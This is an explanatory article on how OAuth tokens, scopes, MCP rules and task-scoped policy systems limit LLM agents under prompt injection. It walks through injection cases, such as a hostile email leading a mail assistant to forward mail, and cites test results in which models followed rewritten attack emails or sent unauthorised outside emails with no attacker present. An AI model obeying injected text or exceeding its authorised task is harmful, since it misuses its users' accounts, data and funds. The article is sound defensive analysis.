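# Access tokens and user permissions as limits on LLM agents, and how those limits fail

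## Access tokens, user permissions and injected instructions

An LLM agent is a program in which a language model chooses and issues tool calls to carry out a user's task. A tool call is a structured request from the model to an outside service, made up of an action, a resource and arguments. For example, a model may ask to send mail (the action) from an account (the resource) with a given address and text (the arguments). Agents use tool calls on mail, files, code and payments, with authority that belongs to a person or an organisation. They usually carry this authority as an access token, a credential that a program shows to a service to prove it may act, most often for a named user. The service also keeps its own record of user permissions, which are what that user may see or do, whichever program acts for them.

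Access tokens and user permissions are older than LLM agents. Engineers built them to keep programs from getting more access than they need and to contain the damage when someone steals a credential. Agents add a new risk because they read text that strangers wrote, and a model may follow an instruction in that text as though the user had given it. Nobody can reliably prevent this, so the token and the permissions have to limit the damage. People disagree about how to set that limit.

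### From the user's task to the service and back

A hypothetical mail assistant can read and send its user's mail. The user asks it to summarise one message. The assistant's code sends the model that request and a list of the available tools, one for reading a message and one for sending a message. The model replies with a tool call that names the reading tool and identifies the message.

At this point nothing has happened to the mailbox. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits a request, and the application's code performs the operation. Ordinary code written by the assistant's developer contacts the mail service and attaches the access token. The service checks the token and the user's permissions and returns the message. The code adds the message to the conversation and calls the model again, which produces either another tool call or the finished summary.

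The message comes back as text. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, a tool's result is typically a string, which the model interprets as needed. The model also receives the tool definitions as text, in the system message that holds the developer's standing instructions. So when the model writes its summary, it works from a single document containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and the words of whoever sent the email.

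### What OAuth restricts

The token in this example would normally come from OAuth, a web standard that lets a user grant a program limited access without sharing a password. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes OAuth as the primary method of authorising agents in MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data.

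*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, ed., 2012) first describes the problems that arose when people gave their passwords to other companies' programs. Each program had to store the password, typically in clear text. It could do far more than its job required, and the user couldn't limit its access to part of the account or to a period of time. The user could cut off one program only by changing the password, which cut off all of them. A breach at any of these companies exposed the password and everything it protected.

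OAuth replaces the shared password with an arrangement between four parties. In the mail example they are:

- the user, who owns the mailbox (Hardt's "resource owner");
- the program, here the assistant (the "client");
- the authorisation server, which logs the user in and issues tokens;
- the service that holds the mail (the "resource server"), which the same company may well run.

In the most common form of the exchange, the assistant sends the user's browser to the authorisation server and states what access it wants. The user logs in there, so the assistant never handles the password. If the user approves the request, the server sends back a single-use code, which Hardt recommends should expire within ten minutes. The assistant exchanges the code for an access token and sends that token with every later request. The service must check that the token is valid and unexpired and that its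 scope covers the requested resource.

A token's scope is the list of actions or resources for which it is valid, written as short strings that each add some access. The authorisation server defines these strings, so a program can request only the kinds of access that the provider has defined. If a mail provider offers one string for reading the mailbox and another for sending, no program can use them to request permission to read only a single message. The authorisation server may grant less than the program requested, and Hardt advises programs to request the minimum they need.

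A token's audience is the one service it is meant for. In its January 2025 security guidance for OAuth, the IETF, the body that publishes the internet's technical standards, recommended restricting every token to its audience. Each service then has to check, on every request, that the token was meant for it, and refuse the request if it was not. A payroll system, for example, would refuse a token meant for the mail service. The same guidance recommends restricting tokens to particular actions on particular resources, which services also have to check on every request.

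Expiry limits how long an access token works. One of Hardt's sample tokens lasts an hour. But the authorisation server may also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the program can use to get new access tokens of the same or narrower scope. A short expiry therefore limits a thief who has copied an access token much more than it limits the assistant itself, which can go on renewing its access long after the user last approved anything.

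A bearer token works for whoever holds it, including a thief, so the IETF recommends sender-constrained tokens, which work only with a secret key held by the program that received the token. The key does not protect against a hostile instruction in a message, because the program that makes the harmful request is the key's rightful holder.

All these restrictions are based on least privilege, the rule that a program should hold only the authority its task needs. The IETF says a token should carry the minimum "required for the particular application or use case", but for agents the difference between an application and a task matters a great deal. The mail assistant needs permission to send mail because its user will sometimes ask it to, yet summarising a message requires no sending. This gap is small for a conventional program, which does a few things that its developer can list in advance.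 It can be very wide for an agent, and Booth and colleagues pose to the industry the open question of how to establish least privilege when an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

User permissions set an outer limit on what an agent can do, provided that the service checks them as well as the token. If an employee is not allowed to open the personnel files, an agent with that employee's token should not be able to open them. This limit hardly restricts an agent in a personal mailbox, since the user is allowed to read everything in it and write to anyone.

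### Whose authority the agent carries

The token that a user delegates through OAuth is the easiest source of an agent's authority to control. It is tied to a specific user and has a scope, and the user can revoke it without affecting anything else.

Many organisations instead give a program its own account, usually called a service account. OAuth supports this through a grant, described by Hardt, in which the program obtains a token with its own credentials, either to act on its own behalf or under a prior arrangement with the authorisation server. Suppose a company runs one mail assistant for all its staff, using one service account with access to every mailbox. The mail service applies that account's permissions to every request. If a request does not reliably identify the employee behind it, the service cannot apply that employee's permissions, and only the assistant's own code prevents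 one employee from accessing another's mail.

An agent can also work inside a web browser in which the user has already logged in. The browser proves the login with a session cookie, a small piece of data that it attaches to each request, and the agent acts under that cookie. The agent has no separate token and no scope, so it can do whatever the user can do on the site. Cross-site request forgery is a simpler version of this danger. As Hardt describes it, an attacker gets the victim's browser to follow a malicious link to a server that trusts the browser because of its session cookie. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that OpenAI advises users of its browsing agent to work logged out where possible and to give explicit instructions instead of a broad mandate over the inbox.

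When an agent acts under a user's identity, it is also harder to tell from the records which of them acted. The OpenID Foundation (2025), which maintains a login standard built on OAuth, lists delegated authority as an unsolved problem in its white paper on agents. According to Security Boulevard's *Beyond Chatbots* (2025), an article about that paper, current systems cannot distinguish a user's action from one that an agent takes in the user's name, and the proposed remedy is a separate credential showing that the agent is acting for the user. The criticism is plainly right for a logged-in browser session. It is less clear-cut for OAuth tokens, because the authorisation server issues them to a particular program, although Hardt concedes that the 2012 standard gives the service no way to confirm that the program presenting a token is the one that received it. A separate credential would help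 an investigator afterwards, but it would not by itself stop an agent that has the right credential and is following the wrong person's instructions.

### Why a model follows a stranger's instruction

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in content the agent reads, which the model follows as if the user had given it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* says the instruction comes from a third party and compares the technique to phishing.

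Security engineers have tended to compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. In both cases a system treats data as an instruction. But David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that the comparison is misleading. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database engine cannot interpret the input as a command, whatever it contains. A language model has no such separation. It receives one sequence of tokens (here meaning words and fragments of words) and predicts the next one.

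Developers can mark where a message begins and ends, train the model to give priority to the user, or screen incoming text for suspicious content. David C acknowledges that these measures make attacks harder, but describes them as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not inherently make one. He concludes that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be fully preventable.

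Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that separating data from instructions would not be enough, because some attacks work by misrepresenting the situation. A message that asks the assistant to forward an invoice to the accountant may be legitimate, or the "accountant" may be a thief, and the assistant can't tell which from the text alone. They argue that an attacker can always construct a context in which a forbidden flow of information looks legitimate, and that a defender who tightens the rules far enough to prevent this will also block legitimate flows. This impossibility argument concerns what a defence can rule out, and it leaves open how often attacks succeed against a well-trained model.

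OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most of the attacks OpenAI knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. It also describes an e-mail attack, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that worked half the time in testing. The models have changed since then, so the figure may not reflect the current rate. OpenAI concludes from such cases that systems should be designed to limit the harm manipulation does when it succeeds, and this conclusion doesn't depend on the figure. David C similarly advises developers to assume that an injection could do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools, and to rely on safeguards outside the model.

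Injected instructions can cause harm even when an agent has no powerful tools. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition whose organisers built 41 scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. In one example, an agent that sorts mail marks a message about a contract deadline as read, and the user misses the deadline. Almost any useful mail assistant would have permission to mark messages as read.

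### The confused deputy

This kind of problem is known in computer security as the confused deputy: a program with authority is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from Hardy (1988). *The Confused Deputy* tells a story, which Hardy calls "nearly true", about events around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language. To let it write the statistics file, the staff gave it a licence to write any file in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's licence, which covered that file, and let the compiler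 overwrite the billing records.

Hardy finds it hard to blame anyone. The code that wrote debugging output was correct until someone else added the licence. Making the compiler refuse all files in that directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there, and protecting only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and the company, with no way to specify which it was using for a given file. The staff first added a way to switch between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. The rules for opening a file eventually took fourteen logical operators to write down. Each change to the rules either opened a hole in programs that had been secure or broke programs that had worked.

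His preferred repair was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its use. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

Suppose the message the mail assistant is summarising contains a hostile instruction to forward other mail from the mailbox to an outside address. The assistant is then in the compiler's position. Its token corresponds to the licence, the message's sender to the customer who typed in the file name, and the rest of the mailbox to the billing records. The sender has no right to read that mail or send anything from the account, and can do either only through the assistant.

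Hardy's repair works in part for agents. An assistant given only a capability for the one message could not send mail at all. But if it can also send mail, perhaps because the user often asks for replies, something must decide when to use that power. The compiler's programmer decided when to use each authority once, in code, by specifying which file it goes with, whereas an agent's model decides each time, from text that the attacker partly wrote. This is why David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that the classical remedies will cure it. He does endorse one rule, from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. The mail assistant would then lose its power to send as soon as it opened a stranger's message, which would defeat the attack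 but also prevent many of the replies people want from a mail assistant.

If the model obeys the instruction and no such rule is in place, the mail service receives an ordinary request. The token is genuine and unexpired, its audience is the mail service, and its scope includes sending. If the token is sender-constrained, the assistant has supplied the right key. The user has permission to send mail from this account. The recipient may be new, but people often write to new addresses. Comparing the request with the user's task, which was to summarise one message, would reveal the problem, but the task exists only in the conversation between the user and the assistant, and the standard token checks don't refer to it.

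A limit on an agent's authority can fail in four ways. First, the agent can use a valid permission for an improper purpose, because the service checks what the agent may do but not why it is doing it. Second, the permission can give the agent access to more than the user or organisation intended. Third, the agent can do something other than what a person approved. Fourth, the agent can pass work to another program, which then acts with the agent's authority but without the restriction on it.

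## The case for narrowly scoped tokens

The most direct way to limit an agent is to give it a token that covers only what its task requires and let the service refuse everything else. People who favour this approach assume that the model will sometimes follow instructions injected by a stranger. The service never receives those instructions and does not have to detect them. If the agent tries to send mail with a token that covers only reading, the service returns an error.

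### Why the limit belongs outside the model

The best argument for narrowly scoped tokens is that the model may lack the information to decide correctly. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian support their impossibility argument with a proof about an agent that has verified everything it can. Suppose an email says that the head of department has approved a refund, and the agent cannot check whether the approval is real or an attacker invented it. The agent observes the same thing in both cases, so whatever rule it follows, it must pay the refund with the same probability in both. It can therefore stop more attacks only by blocking more genuine refunds. The proof does not establish that every deployment contains such a pair of cases. That depends on what the agent can verify, and a cryptographic signature showing who sent the message would settle some of them.

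Limiting a token's permissions does not avoid this trade-off, but it fixes the choice before the agent reads anything. If the token does not cover payments, the agent cannot pay a fraudulent refund, however convincing the email is. It cannot pay a genuine one either, which is harmless if the user only asked for a summary of the email but a nuisance if they asked the agent to deal with it.

The same researchers tested how well models judge such emails. Their simulated assistant had a tool for sending mail, but the user asked only for a summary, so the assistant should never have sent anything. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model from Meta, sent mail in 49.8% of cases when the email made an ordinary request and in 54.0% when it also claimed authority. SecAlign-70B, a version of that model with extra training against prompt injection, sent mail more often, in 85.1% and 88.2% of cases.

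Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent mail less than 1% of the time in response to emails of this kind. The researchers then had a second copy of the model rewrite the emails, giving it the assistant's standing instructions and up to 15 attempts in each of three runs. The rewritten emails got the assistant to send mail in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The best of them also worked, unchanged, on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%. Newer models may do better, but the jump from under 1% to 96.7% on a single model suggests that a low rate against fixed attacks is weak evidence of how a model will respond to a persistent attacker. A read-only token would have prevented the assistant from sending any of these messages.

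Models also overstep without any attacker. In another of their tests, a colleague's email made two requests, one that the user had authorised, such as opening a ticket, and one that the user had not, which was to email somebody outside the organisation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside email in 6% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user explicitly said that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to zero for the first two models and to 12% for GPT-5.2. The authorised request never required the mail tool, so a token that did not cover sending email would have prevented all of these errors without interfering with the task.

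### What each restriction prevents

Of a token's restrictions, scope most directly limits what an injected instruction can make an agent do. A read-only token stops the agent from deleting a file, but the token must be limited to a particular file to stop the agent from reading others.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that an agent start with low-risk reading operations and gain further scopes when it first needs them. It warns against wildcard scopes and against bundling unrelated privileges to avoid asking the user again later. Besides improving security, narrow scopes let an organisation revoke one scope without interrupting the agent's other work and keep clearer records of what each operation was for. The document also warns services not to rely on a token's scopes alone. They still have to apply their own authorisation rules, including the user's permissions.

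Short expiry mainly limits a thief who has copied an access token. A thief who has copied the refresh token could keep requesting new access tokens, so many authorisation servers replace the refresh token each time the program uses it. The thief's copy then stops working once the legitimate program renews its access.

Audience binding matters because an agent may connect to dozens of services, some run by people its user has never heard of. Without it, the operator of one service could take the token the agent presented and use it at another. In MCP, the agent's side of the connection (the client) names the intended service when it requests a token, and the service must check that the token was meant for it. This works only if the authorisation server supports the feature and writes the intended audience into the token.

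An attacker who runs an authorisation server can try something similar one step earlier, by getting the client to send them a code or token that an honest authorisation server issued. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) describes this "mix-up" attack as more prevalent where a single client deals with many servers, as in MCP. Its July 2026 revision requires the client to record which authorisation server it is using and to reject any response that names a different one.

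An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents, and many of these servers work by calling another company's service. A mail tool, for instance, may translate the agent's tool calls into requests to a mail provider. MCP forbids token passthrough, in which the server forwards whatever token the agent supplied, even though this is the easy way to build such a tool. *Security Best Practices* explains that forwarding can bypass controls, such as limits on the number of requests, that depend on knowing whom a token was for. The mail provider may also log the request under the wrong program's identity. And if several services accept the same token, an attacker who compromises one of them can use the token to reach the others.

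The MCP server must instead obtain a separate token from the mail provider's authorisation server. This fixes the problems above, but the mail provider receives only the second token, so the scope of the agent's own token limits the agent only if the MCP server enforces it. The ban does not require the second token to be as narrow as the agent's.

DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) is a way to make a token sender-constrained. Under the IETF's *RFC 9449*, the program holds a public and a private cryptographic key. The authorisation server ties the token to the public key, and the program sends a short signed statement with each request to prove that it holds the private key. The signature covers the type of request, the address of the service, the time and a fingerprint of the token, but not the body of the request, where an email's recipient and text would usually be.

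### What MCP requires and what it recommends

By July 2026 developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). This suggests that MCP's rules affect a large number of agents, although downloads don't measure how many are deployed.

Authorisation is optional in the Model Context Protocol specification of 28 July 2026. Developers who support it should follow the specification's authorisation rules for connections over the web. A server that runs on the user's own machine and exchanges data with the agent directly should not follow those rules, and should instead take its credentials from the machine's settings. The main rules on tokens for developers who implement authorisation, including those in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), are as follows.

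| Rule | Applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Name the intended server when requesting a token | Client | Mandatory |
| Reject tokens meant for another service | Server | Mandatory |
| Never pass a received token to another service | Server | Mandatory |
| Replace refresh tokens held by programs that cannot keep a secret | Authorisation server | Mandatory |
| Issue short-lived access tokens | Authorisation server | Recommended |
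| Tell the client which scopes it needs | Server | Recommended |
| Request only the necessary scopes | Client | Recommended |

Most of the mandatory rules govern where a token works. The rules that limit its scope protect most against injected instructions, but they are recommendations because the people who wrote the protocol cannot know the right scopes for every service that uses it.

When a server gives no guidance on scopes, the client should request every scope on the server's published list. *Security Best Practices* argues that a general-purpose client seldom knows enough about a service to choose, and that the user and the authorisation server can still grant fewer scopes. The list should contain only the minimum for basic use, but the same document names publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. If a server's developer makes that mistake, a client that follows the rules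 requests every possible scope.

Sender-constrained tokens are further off. The Model Context Protocol specification has clients present access tokens as bearer tokens. DPoP would bind each token to a key held by the client, but in August 2026 the protocol's roadmap still listed finalising DPoP and driving its adoption as future work.

### Asking for more scope during a task

An agent with a narrow token will sometimes need more permissions. Suppose the user of the mail assistant reads a summary and asks the assistant to send a reply. The assistant's token covers only reading, so the server refuses the request with an error that should list the scopes required. The client then starts a new authorisation for those scopes and the ones it had already requested. If the user agrees, the client receives a token for both reading and sending, and retries the request. Model Context Protocol calls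 this step-up authorisation and recommends that clients acting for a user attempt it, with a limit on retries.

The client combines the lists because the server only has to name the scopes that the current request needs. If the client asked for those alone, its new token could send mail but not read it, and the client would have to ask the user for permission again before the next summary. Combining the lists on the client's side also means that the server does not have to keep track of the scopes each client already has.

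The drawback is that a token tends to accumulate scopes, because the step-up procedure adds them but has no step that removes them when the task is over. If a user grants permission to send one reply today and the client keeps using the wider token, tomorrow's request to summarise a message will also run with permission to send. An application can avoid this by discarding the token and starting again with a narrow one, but the user will then see more consent screens. By contrast, *Security Best Practices* recommends that a server ask for related scopes that "commonly work together" as well as the one it needs, to reduce interruptions.

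With step-up authorization, when the server refuses a request to send mail because the token lacks the required scope, a client that follows the recommendation asks the user to grant it. The client asks whether the request came from the user or from a hostile message, so an attack sent in such a message fails only if the user declines.

### Compromise and consequence

Evaluations of agents often report a single rate of successful attacks, which combines how often the model makes a request outside the user's task with how often the service carries it out. Hagverdiyev (2026) measures the two separately in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*.

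Let q be the model's tool call, and let I be the set of requests that the user's task authorises. Let p be the policy by which the service decides what to run. Then compromise (C) and harmful execution (H) are:

- C = 1 if q lies outside I, and 0 otherwise;
- H = 1 if C = 1 and the service runs q under policy p, and 0 otherwise.

A model that resists injection better lowers C. A narrower token leaves C where it is and lowers H.

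The experiment used 128 scenarios, divided equally among files, calendars, mail and payments. In each, the agent retrieved content for an ordinary task, and the content included an instruction to destroy something, disclose something, cause an effect outside the system or extend the agent's authority. Five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a local computer, each ran every scenario ten times. All the files, messages and payments were simulated.

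Once a model had read the hostile content, Hagverdiyev froze its next request and submitted it unchanged under four policies, resetting the simulated service each time:

- a broad bearer token with a valid signature, audience and expiry, but no limit on actions or resources;
- a scoped token listing the actions and resources that the task allowed;
- a token with the same scopes and DPoP;
- the same scopes, checked by a separate program called Open Policy Agent.

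Replaying the same request matters because a model's choices are partly random. With a new request for each policy, one policy could look safer only because the model behaved better that time.

| Model | Valid decisions | Outside the task (C) | Ran under the broad token (H) | Rate of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,280 | 522 | 484 | 37.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,267 | 629 | 465 | 36.7% |
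| Gemma 3 4B | 1,280 | 636 | 454 | 35.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 1,277 | 154 | 133 | 10.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,270 | 113 | 113 | 8.9% |

Under all three scoped policies, H was zero for every model. The models made 2,054 out-of-scope requests, of which 1,649 ran under the broad token. The other 405 failed even under that token, so their failure can't be credited to scoping. One of them was a request for a calendar that the service could not find.

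The zero is weak evidence for narrow scoping, because Hagverdiyev counts a request as compromised when its action and resource are not on the task's list, and the scoped policies refuse requests for the same reason. Only a bug in the enforcement code could have produced a different result, and Hagverdiyev acknowledges that a correctly enforced boundary should produce zero. The broad token's results are more informative. About a quarter of all valid decisions under it ended in a harmful action, but that token is a very permissive baseline. A mail token that covers reading and sending would fall somewhere between the broad token and the scoped ones.

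Adding DPoP and Open Policy Agent to the scopes prevented no more harm than the scopes did alone, which is unsurprising since nobody in the main experiment stole a token. In separate checks, the DPoP service handled all eight test cases correctly, including one where someone used a stolen token without its key.

The agent usually continued safely after a refusal. The model got another turn each time, and Hagverdiyev counted what it did next as safe if it either stopped using tools or made a permitted request that succeeded. This happened in 54% of cases for Mistral with the scoped token and in every case for Qwen3. None of these second attempts caused harm. An agent that gives up also counts as safe, so the figures do not measure how often the user got the right answer.

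Hagverdiyev also ran a small test with Llama 3.2 3B on six banking and calendar tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used simulated environment that scores both attacks and completed tasks. With injected text, the attack succeeded in 11 of 24 runs under the broad policy and in none of 24 under the scoped one. The agent completed the user's task in 5 runs under the broad policy and 6 under the scoped one. These results show no sign that narrow scopes made the agent less useful, but a model that fails most of its tasks is a poor test of that. In several runs the agent never reached the hostile text.

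The scopes had nothing to block in tests of two larger hosted models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. The models made 487 valid decisions between them after reading the hostile content, and none was outside the task. This does not show that they can do without scoped tokens, because Hagverdiyev used simple, fixed injections. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that a model could resist nearly all of their fixed emails and still follow rewritten ones.

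The value of scoping depends mostly on where the scopes come from and how much harm an agent can do within them, and the experiment leaves both questions open. Hagverdiyev supplied the permitted actions and resources for every task in advance. A real agent receives requests that nobody has prepared for, and deriving scopes automatically is a separate research problem. The main experiment did not measure harm within scope, but in an early pilot, an agent with permission to make a payment made it twice. Both payments matched the scope, which listed permitted actions and resources but did not limit how many times the agent could perform each action.

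### What a read-only token stops

One of Hagverdiyev's scenarios closely resembles the mail assistant. The user told the agent to search one mailbox and not to send anything. The hostile text contained an instruction to send a message to an outside address, and Llama 3.2 3B tried to follow it. The service sent the message under the broad token and refused under all three scoped policies. After each refusal, the model went back and performed the search.

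A read-only token would protect the mail assistant in the same way. If a hostile message led the assistant to try to forward the user's mail, reply to the sender or delete a conversation, the mail service would reject the request. It would probably also reject a request to mark a message as read, since that changes the mailbox. The token could therefore prevent the missed contract deadline described earlier.

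The token would not stop the assistant from reading other messages. In another of Hagverdiyev's scenarios, a model asked to summarise an inventory file tried to read the payroll file instead. The service refused only because the scope named the inventory file. A general permission to read files would have allowed the request, just as permission to read a mailbox lets the assistant open everything in it. To prevent the assistant from doing so, the mail provider would have to offer scopes for single messages or folders.

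A narrow token would not protect the summary either. A hostile message could lead the assistant to misreport a payment date or leave out a warning, and the mail service would have no request to refuse, because the assistant writes the summary without calling any tool. The assistant could also include details from another message. This may do little harm if the user is the only reader, but many agents hold a second token for a service that can publish or share text. Even if each token is narrow, the two together let the agent read private mail and send it elsewhere.

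Scoping is hardest when the task itself needs the dangerous permission. If the user asks the assistant to answer a message, its token must allow sending, and an injected request to forward the mailbox would use the same action from the same account. Only the recipient and the text would differ. Hagverdiyev's simulated mail service treats the recipient as the resource, so a scope there can permit messages to only one address. That would stop the forwarding, but it would not control what the reply contained, and somebody would have to put the right address into the token before the assistant read its first message.

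## The case for authorising each task and each argument

A user who asks an agent to pay Bob $100 cares who gets the money and how much, but a scope for making payments lets the agent pay any amount to anyone. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond OAuth* that the problem arises because a scope describes a tool, such as "transfer", and not a particular use of it. They favour task-scoped authorisation, which grants authority for one task, checks the action, resource and arguments of each call against that authority, and ends the authority when the task is over.

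Finer scopes cannot cover every task a user might give an agent. A bank could offer one scope for payments up to $500 and another for payments to Bob, but it would need a scope for every combination of recipient and amount. No scope written in advance could express "pay a quarter of my Citi balance", because the amount isn't known until the agent checks the balance. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, lets a program request permission for specific values, such as a payment of $100 to Bob. Sharma and colleagues object that each call would then need its own authorisation, and that users who get many such requests switch on automatic approval.

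A general spending limit doesn't solve the problem either. If a company caps agent payments at $500 and the user asks for a payment of $100, the agent can still pay $499.

### A policy for one task

Suppose the user asks the mail assistant to summarise this week's messages about an office move and send the summary to Alice, and gives her address. A policy for this task might block every call except those that search for and read those messages and one that sends a single message to Alice's address.

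Someone has to write these rules, preferably before the assistant opens its first message, because a stranger's text could influence rules written later. The assistant then works as usual, except that a separate program first checks the tool name and arguments of each call against the rules. This program contains no language model, so a persuasive message cannot change how it applies the rules. If the call matches a rule, the program passes it to the mail service. Otherwise, it can return an error to the assistant, end the task or ask the user.

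Suppose one of the messages contains a hostile instruction to forward the mailbox to an outside address, and the model follows it. Ordinary token checks would allow the email, but the checking program blocks it because the recipient isn't Alice. The assistant receives an error and can still finish the summary.

The policy does much less to protect the summary. Nobody can specify its wording in advance, so the rule has to allow any text in the message. The hostile instruction could lead the assistant to include a password from another message or change the date of the move, and the checking program would let the summary through. Preventing this requires rules about which data may go into an outgoing message. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, treats arguments as only one of the levels at which least privilege should apply. The others include the tools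 an agent can see, the data a tool returns and the authority the agent gives to sub-agents.

### Who writes the policy

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, build the policy from documentation that services already publish. For each OAuth scope, the documentation lists the operations that the scope permits. If one scope permits everything that another does and more, MiniScope ranks it as broader. The agent submits a plan of the tool calls it intends to make, and MiniScope looks for the smallest permissions that cover the plan. Formally, it minimises

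Σ cost(v) · x(v)

where x(v) is 1 if MiniScope selects scope v and 0 if it does not, and cost(v) depends on how many operations the scope permits. The selected scopes must cover every call in the plan. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately would not always give the best answer, because services often accept several scopes for the same operation. Google Calendar does so for 24 of its 37 operations.

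The user sees the resulting scopes and can refuse them or allow them once, for the session, or permanently. MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent and forwards a call only if the granted scopes cover it.

MiniScope calculates the scope without a language model, but a language model writes the plan. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. If a plan includes such a tool, MiniScope finds the narrowest scope for that tool, and the user has to notice that the task didn't need it. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether its best answer is unique. Two scopes might each cover the plan but permit different additional actions.

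MiniScope's main weakness here is that it does not check arguments, so once the user has allowed sending, the assistant can write to anyone. Zhu and colleagues chose this design because they expect users to stop reading detailed prompts. They leave limits on particular recipients as an optional extension.

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the policy. The model receives the user's request and the tool definitions before the agent has read anything else. It produces rules such as "allow the mail tool only when the recipient is Alice", and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. The model can propose a new policy as the agent learns more.

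Those later proposals are risky because the model has by then seen text that a stranger may have written. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy with the current one, using an SMT solver, a program that can prove whether a logical statement holds for every possible value. Let A(P) be the set of calls that the current policy P allows, and A(P′) the set that the proposed policy P′ allows. Then:

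- if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), the proposal only removes permissions, and Progent applies it automatically;
- otherwise the proposal adds at least one permission, and Progent requires approval.

Progent lets the model narrow an agent's permissions without approval. For example, if the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model can restrict a general Slack posting permission to messages to that user. Expanding permissions, such as starting to send mail, needs approval. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink, even if a hostile message has fooled the model. However, developers can configure Progent to approve every expansion automatically, which removes this protection.

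PAuth, the system in *Beyond OAuth*, moves both the policy and the check to the services. The user signs the text of the task, and every service involved receives it. A model at each service translates the text into a short program in a restricted language. Ordinary code then extracts the part of the program that determines which call that service should expect. Sharma and colleagues call this part a natural-language slice.

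In one example, the user asks the agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the Citi balance is over $1,000. Under its slice, Chase should expect a transfer to Citi of a quarter of that balance, provided that the balance exceeds $1,000. Chase can't rely on the agent to report the balance honestly, so Citi signs the balance and a record of the call that produced it. If Citi reports $1,200, Chase accepts a transfer of $300 to Citi. If the agent requests $301, or names another recipient, Chase asks the user about that specific payment.

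PAuth's security does not depend on the agent, so it would hold even if malware had taken over the agent's code. But every service needs a language model and can read the user's task. The design also assumes that each model translates the task correctly and that the user reads every task carefully before signing.

An organisation can instead write the rules by hand. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) presents a checking program called ScopeGate and insists that no part of its policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly. Otherwise, the injection that corrupts a call could also corrupt the rule meant to stop it. This objection is weaker against Progent's initial policy and PAuth's slices, because the models that write them receive only the request and the tool definitions. But Zhu and colleagues note that users may paste text from a web page into the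 request, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a manipulated prompt could yield a slice broader than the user intended.

Handwritten rules avoid that danger, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), in its review of Progent, describes writing them as error-prone. The operator who writes them also can't anticipate what each user will ask. An operator can list a merchant's verified bank accounts, for example, but can't know that today's user wants to write to Alice. ScopeGate therefore checks arguments but is not fully task-scoped.

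| System | Source of the policy | When the rules take effect | Where the check runs | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniScope | Published scopes and the agent's plan, with the user's approval | Before each plan runs | Between the agent and the service | The agent gets an error, and the user can revise the request |
| Progent | A model reading the task | Before the first call, with later updates | Between the agent and its tools | The agent gets an error and tries another way (default in the tests) |
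| PAuth | A model at each service, reading the task | When the user submits the task | At the service | The service asks the user |
| ScopeGate | The operator | Before the conversation | Between the model and its tools | The call fails |

Organisations can also combine general and specific policies. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the data's owner sets the most that any agent may do, and a second policy for a particular agent can only narrow that limit. An agent's developer therefore can't restore access that the owner has withheld. Progent likewise lets an organisation set fixed rules that task-specific policies can't override.

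### What the tests found

The evaluations of these systems measure different things, so nobody can use them to rank the systems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says the field has no agreed evaluation criteria and argues that researchers should report wrongly refused calls, delays and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented.

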